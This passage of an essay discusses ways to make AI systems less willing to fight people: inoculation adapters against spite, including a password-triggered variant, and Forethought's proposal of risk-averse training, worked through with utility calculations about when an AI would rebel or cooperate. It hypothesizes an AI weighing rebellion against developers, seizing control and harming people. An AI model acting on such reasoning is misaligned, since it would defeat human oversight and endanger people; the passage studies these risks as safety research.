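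Some of the remedies carry a more direct risk. A developer who wanted to use an inoculation adapter against spite would first have to train an adapter that makes a model spiteful, which someone could steal and attach to another model. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tested a variant in which the unwanted behaviour appears mainly when the instruction includes a particular password. A company could remove the password from its customers' requests, but an employee who knew it might still bring out the behaviour. Developers can reduce these risks by deleting the adapters and experimenting on small models with little ability to do harm.

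### Making fights less attractive

Developers could also make an AI less willing to fight without changing its attitude to others. Forethought proposes training AIs to be risk-averse about resources, so that each additional dollar is worth less to them than the last. Such an AI would rather have $40 for certain than an even chance of $100. Its utility from a wealth of w dollars would be roughly

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

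where a larger α means more aversion to risk.

In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100, and fighting gives each an even chance of gaining $80 or losing $20. That gamble is worth $30 to someone who is risk-neutral, but only $18 to someone who is risk-averse with α = 0.01. If both people are this risk-averse, they will accept any split that gives each at least $18, so the bargaining range grows from $40 to $64.

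This makes a deal easier to reach but leaves the AI open to exploitation, just as removing spite can. An opponent that knew the AI was risk-averse could keep $82 instead of $70.

Forethought is mainly concerned with rebellion against people. Suppose an AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that developers have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it. If the AI is risk-averse, with α = 0.01, it would cooperate for about $394, even if a successful rebellion would give it the whole universe. A risk-neutral AI would cooperate only if it were promised nearly all of the universe.

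Risk aversion is also much easier to train than an absence of spite, because developers can calculate which gamble an AI should take but can't easily tell whether a punishment was spiteful. They can train on small sums and test on larger ones. In early experiments that Forethought describes, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to enormous ones. The training could have side effects, such as bringing out a timid persona.

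But a little spite could undo the agreement. Under this utility function, no amount of money is worth more than 1 to the AI, so a 51% chance of payment is worth at most 0.51. If the AI also values the harm it could do after a successful rebellion at s, then rebelling is worth 0.5(1 + s), which exceeds 0.51 whenever s is above 0.02. No payment would then be large enough, and developers would be very unlikely to let the AI spend the money on hurting people. Developers could do more by becoming more trustworthy. If the AI thought they had a 90% chance of paying, a large enough payment would work as long as s was below 0.8.

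Forethought acknowledges that risk aversion offers little protection against an AI that is almost certain to win. It offers even less once the AI has taken control, because hurting people who can't fight back carries little risk.
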